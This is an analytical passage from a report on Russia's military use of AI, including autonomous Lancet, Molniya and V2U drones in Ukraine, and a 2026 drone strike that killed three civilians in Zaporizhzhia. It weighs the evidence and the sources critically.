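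Russia lags the United States and China by three to five years in generative AI, according to an assessment that Sokolov found on the website of a government-linked centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics. Counting back from December 2025, that would put Russian developers where their American and Chinese counterparts were between late 2020 and late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The estimate is more believable because a state-linked body published it even though it is unflattering to Russia, but a lag in years is a rough measure, and Sokolov does not explain how the centre calculated it.

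Russian users have access to newer models because Russian developers adapt open-weight ones, including Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. Adapting a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train one. The lag in Russia's own models therefore weakens its claim to sovereign AI much more than its ability to sort reports or search documents. The lag matters even less for drones, because a model can recognize trucks without being able to write well in Russian.

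Borrowing foreign models is risky because their developers may stop releasing the best ones, and a military user can't easily rule out hidden flaws in a model someone else trained. Some officials also use models that run on foreign machines. At a meeting with Putin in December 2025, the technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned that officials were using Western language models for daily work and would inevitably leak state secrets.

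### Specialists who left

Both CSIS and Sokolov say that technical specialists left Russia after the invasion, but neither says how many. The best-known official figure is from December 2022, when the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, roughly a tenth of the IT workforce. He added that most of them still worked for Russian companies. The figure doesn't count AI researchers separately, and it is too old to show how many people have since returned.

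New graduates will fill part of the gap, but they cannot immediately replace engineers with ten years' experience. Russian universities would have produced about 17,000 AI specialists between 2022 and 2025 if the country had kept to the steady growth that its 2030 target requires. That figure is hypothetical, not a count of actual graduates.

This shortage probably harms drone work least, because a few good programmers can adapt a public recognition model and thousands of units can copy the result. It harms frontier research more, because relatively few people anywhere have trained a very large model. Command and logistics software for the whole force also needs experienced teams who stay for years to connect old systems and fix what breaks. Sokolov thinks the military is interested in AI partly because it could reduce the need for such people. In November 2025 the defence ministry held its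 first "All-Army AI Festival" at a military school in Tver, where cadets showed a program that searches Telegram channels for terrorist threats.

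## What has been observed in the war in Ukraine

Russian drones carry AI mainly because of jamming, which both armies use against each other's drones. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, found ordinary first-person-view drones "highly susceptible" to jamming, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

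Good figures for the effect of jamming on drone strikes are rare. The closest is an October estimate by Kirichenko (2025) that AI had raised the accuracy of first-person-view strikes from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. At those rates, ten hits would take 20 to 33 drones without AI but only 12 or 13 with it. Jamming probably explains much of the difference, though pilots miss for other reasons too. The 80 per cent figure also looks high. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that machine vision still worked "mediocrely" on small front-line drones, whose cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

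One way round jamming is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries the video, leaving no radio signal to jam. The cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and can't stay up as long. Ukrainian developers tested such drones months before Russia began mass-producing them, according to Espreso's *From test to threat* (2025). The other way round jamming is to have software do part of the pilot's job. ISW thinks Russia turned to cable in 2024 partly to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature.

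### Lancet

A person chooses the target of the Lancet, ZALA's loitering munition. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that for the final approach he can switch on an AI feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". CSIS infers that this is IRRA, software that ZALA's civilian drones use to spot fires and faults in energy infrastructure. The similar name is weak evidence, but sharing software between civilian and military drones would fit the way ZALA works.

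ZALA has also credited the Lancet with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian technical specialists who studied footage of one such strike doubted that software had steered the final approach, because the flight path looked as if a pilot had flown it. The operator's account could still be true, because the Lancet may have the feature even if it was off during that strike.

In an earlier video, from January 2024, a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, then veers off at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. ISW lists this among several reported glitches from that winter. ZALA has reportedly retrained the software since then, so the video is a poor guide to how the Lancet performs now.

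### Molniya

Volunteers and civilian engineers built the first Molniya, a small fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, in garage workshops. It appeared in combat reports in May 2024. The state then paid to expand production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of it, according to Russian military bloggers cited by CSIS. If the company is connected to the volunteer battalion of the same name, it was not an obvious choice, because a defence ministry production centre at the battalion's base reportedly made cheap, ineffective drones that Ukrainian jammers could defeat, according to ISW.

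The Molniya's basic AI function is lock-on, a simple form of terminal guidance. The operator marks part of the picture, and the software follows whatever stands out there without classifying it. CSIS reports that all Molniya variants in mass production now have basic AI functions.

In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. A Lancet costs around $50,000, so the 400 would have cost about $20 million. The Molniya's reported price ranges from $300 for the original to $5,000 for a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link. Even at $5,000 each, the 2,200 Molniya-2s would have cost $11 million. Lancets may well hit their targets more often, but their hit rate would have to be several times as high to make up for the smaller number launched.

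### V2U

The V2U is the Russian drone with the best evidence of autonomous target selection over several months. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself. It also had a manual mode in which an operator could control it through a Ukrainian mobile network, as Kohanets reported in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

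Examples of this drone that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other outside link, so nobody could have approved their targets during the flight. Software probably chose the targets, because the later drones also carried on-board software trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people. The missing modem alone doesn't prove this, since a drone can also fly blind to fixed coordinates. Navigation by camera doesn't prove it either, since American Tomahawk cruise missiles had it in the 1980s, as the Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026) notes in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

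The most dramatic V2U incident is weaker evidence of autonomy. In May 2025, seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as a group decision by the drones. But the attack came about five months before Ukraine recovered the V2Us without modems, and an operator could have redirected the drones over a mobile link.

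The same doubt applies to the six V2Us with differently coloured wings that a Ukrainian radio specialist saw flying together that month. CSIS thinks the drones may recognise one another by their markings, but says it can't confirm this. According to ISW, Russia was reportedly already flying 30 to 50 drones a day in test groups of two to six, or roughly 900 to 1,500 a month if it kept up that rate.

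### The strike of 6 July 2026

By mid-2026 Russia was putting similar software on the much more numerous Molniya drone. Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous drones against the city of Zaporizhzhia in May. In late June, Ukrainian interceptor drones brought down AI-equipped Molniyas there for the first time, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026).

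On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a city petrol station that its operators had chosen before launch. Once the drone was close, its software reportedly selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which developers had trained it to recognise. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reconstructed the attack from interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

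The drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station, hit a wall and exploded without reaching the tanks. The blast killed three people, whom the Russian investigative outlet The Insider names as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The drone was one of about six flying together without sending radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas in the wreckage of this drone and others that had struck the city. The data on the computer were not encrypted, and the investigators said they could see stored pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone was to attack.

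Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Officials showed the reporters the remains of two such drones, and Nvidia identified the minicomputers from photographs. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account of that drone's software therefore depends on Ukrainian investigators. The lack of radio signals supports their detailed account, but no independent laboratory has published an examination of the code.

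Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Three months earlier, her drone study had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the injured.

Russian personnel chose a civilian petrol station and the kinds of object to attack there. If the Ukrainian account is right, the software then selected a tank, and three people died because the drone crashed on the way. It would therefore be misleading to say that the software decided to kill them. Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool". The lack of an operator still mattered, because nobody could steer the drone away from the wall or call off the attack.

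Similar hardware has appeared in heavier weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine confirmed the first Shahed long-range attack drone with a camera and an AI module, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* (2026). In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported the same Nvidia minicomputer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. A minicomputer can be used for navigation alone, so these finds are weaker evidence than the target lists from Zaporizhzhia.

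### Is Russia ahead of Ukraine?

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said in September 2026 that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI drones. He was most struck that Russia had put AI on its cheapest drone "across the entire frontline", according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

Beskrestnov's claim is narrower than the headlines suggest. He said that Ukraine had started earlier with AI that finds camouflaged targets in reconnaissance images, and that it has working prototypes of autonomous attack drones. *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling* reports from the same interview that Ukraine lacks a suitable drone it can build by the tens of thousands. Beskrestnov has little reason to flatter Russia, but as an adviser who wants Ukraine to move faster, he has a reason to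 stress the danger.

It is hard to tell how many of Russia's Molniyas have the newer software. In July Beskrestnov said that AI versions were appearing on all fronts and that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds a month, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). That is almost 14 times the number of Molniya-2 launches reported for September 2025. Yet Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports no more than ten launches a day, or 300 a month, in the Zaporizhzhia sector, one of the places where Russia tests new drones. Production may have risen sharply, or one of the figures may be wrong.

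Euromaidan Press also reports a preliminary Ukrainian assessment that one brigade is the main user of the autonomous version, alongside Rubicon, an elite drone unit and training centre that Russia's defence ministry set up in 2024. That sounds more like a large trial than standard equipment. In the September interview, Beskrestnov said Russia could reach thousands or tens of thousands of such drones.

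Russian commentators agreed with him. Experts who spoke to RT called Russia's results outstanding and expected AI drones to become common in the army soon. In an interview with Koshechkina (2026), *Военный эксперт раскрыл подробности о российских дронах-камикадзе с ИИ*, the military commentator Alexei Leonkov said that AI helps the Molniya work under jamming. But he also credited the Russian communications systems that have replaced Starlink, the American satellite internet service. Better communications would not help a drone with no antenna, so he may have been describing the older Molniya, which has an operator.

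Ukraine's record makes a clear Russian lead doubtful. In March 2026, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said that its Bumblebee drones, from a company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can work with or without a pilot (Naidonova, 2026, *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*). By July, Trench Art was reporting that autonomous Ukrainian drones were heavily attacking Russian supply lines. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told Kramer that Ukraine had also tested fully autonomous drones, and Meduza places those tests in occupied Crimea.

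These reports may not contradict Beskrestnov, because "autonomous" can include drones whose targets a person still chooses. For example, Fedorov said in June that an operator of Ukraine's AI-guided interceptors selects an incoming Shahed on the screen, and the software then flies the interceptor to it. Ukraine may well be ahead in some kinds of AI drones and behind in cheap ones that select their own targets.

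Jamming is no use against a drone that has no radio link and does not need satellite navigation, so Ukraine increasingly shoots such drones down. According to Euromaidan Press, the makes of interceptor that caught the first AI Molniyas accounted for 43 per cent of all Molniyas Ukraine brought down in March 2026. Interception costs more than jamming, which can disable many drones without using up a weapon on each. Ukraine could also use decoys, since software that identifies targets by appearance might attack a convincing dummy, but it is unclear how well they work.

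Russia is testing a fibre-optic version of its Molniya drone, according to Beskrestnov. It would have less reason to use a cable if on-board software could already do everything a pilot can.

### Svod and other command software

AI in command posts is harder to observe than AI on drones because it leaves no wreckage. The best-known Russian project is Svod, which is meant to give front-line commanders a shared, up-to-date picture of the battlefield. In January 2026, Russia was preparing to deploy it, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called "Svod"* (2026), which relied on a Forbes analysis. The article doesn't establish how many units have Svod or whether it has improved their decisions.

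Svod is part of a more modest approach than Russia once took. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russia no longer prioritizes a single automated command system for the whole force. Russia now puts more effort into software for particular tactical tasks, such as passing a target from a reconnaissance drone to a strike team.

Some of that software is in use. CSIS reports that volunteer drone schools teach Glaz/Groza, a combat system that coordinates reconnaissance and strikes. Glaz/Groza is better evidence of Russian practice than Svod, but it may not contain any AI, since software can coordinate strikes without it. Other projects are still promises. In June 2026 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said that AI was actively entering air defence and that results were due by November, according to BFM's *Белоусов: ИИ активно внедряется в ПВО* (2026).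 November has passed, but that doesn't tell us whether air-defence crews have the software.

Ukraine had a clear lead in combining battlefield data in 2025. Its Delta system already brought together information from drones, satellites, cameras and scouts for all branches of its forces, and used AI to help find targets in video. ISW argued that Russia would need a similar system to train its drone software systematically, and found that Russia was still trying to catch up at that point.

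Svod is supposed to make up for the Russian army's rigid top-down command and slow decisions, but those habits could also limit its usefulness. If it showed a drone team and its commander the same truck within seconds, but the team had to wait 20 minutes for permission from two levels up, the truck would probably be gone.

### The reassessment of 2026

Bondar's study and an opinion article by Dubow (2026), *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, both argue that Russia uses AI effectively in war despite its weakness in frontier AI. Bondar describes narrow AI functions that Russia fields cheaply and in large numbers. Dubow also sees Russia becoming a leader in applying machine learning to war.

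Drones do not need frontier models, and Beskrestnov says that Russian drones use a fairly old recognition network that works well. The state can let volunteers try many designs, pay for the few that work at the front, and spread them through Rubicon and the private drone schools. Even a bureaucracy that is bad at inventing things can do this, so much of Zysk's objection to state-led innovation does not apply here.

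Part of the change since 2025 comes from differing definitions of AI. ISW concluded in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale, but it did not count locking on to a target as full AI. CSIS does count it, so the same Molniya drone can support either ISW's conclusion or the opposite one. The newer evidence is of drones that select their own targets, and it is much less clear that Russia has these at scale.

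The biggest gap in the evidence is the share of drones that hit a worthwhile target. The reports on the Lancet, Molniya and V2U give launches, prices and interceptions, but not this share. September's Molniya-2s would have scored 220 hits if one in ten succeeded and 1,320 if six in ten did. Investigators can't work out the share from wreckage, because successful drones destroy themselves and leave a disproportionate number of failures to examine, or from published strike videos, which show too many successes.

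Most of the technical evidence also comes from Ukraine, which has the wreckage and wants its allies to take the threat seriously. That is a reason for caution, but Ukrainian specialists have not accepted every claim about Russian weapons. They doubted the Lancet film, and those who spoke to CSIS could not confirm Kronshtadt's swarms.

AI on drones has not made up for the Russian army's wider problems. Tucker's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026) reports that in the spring and summer of 2026 Ukraine was retaking territory with air and ground drones while risking fewer soldiers. An assessment in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes the gains partly to drones, but more to Ukraine's better coordination of drones with infantry and artillery. Russia's rigid command makes such coordination difficult, however good the software on each drone is.

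The Kremlin could also damage the arrangement between volunteers and soldiers that produced the Molniya drone. ISW reported in 2025 that the Kremlin was tightening control over volunteer groups, limiting their fundraising and keeping some of them away from the front, where they had learned what soldiers needed.
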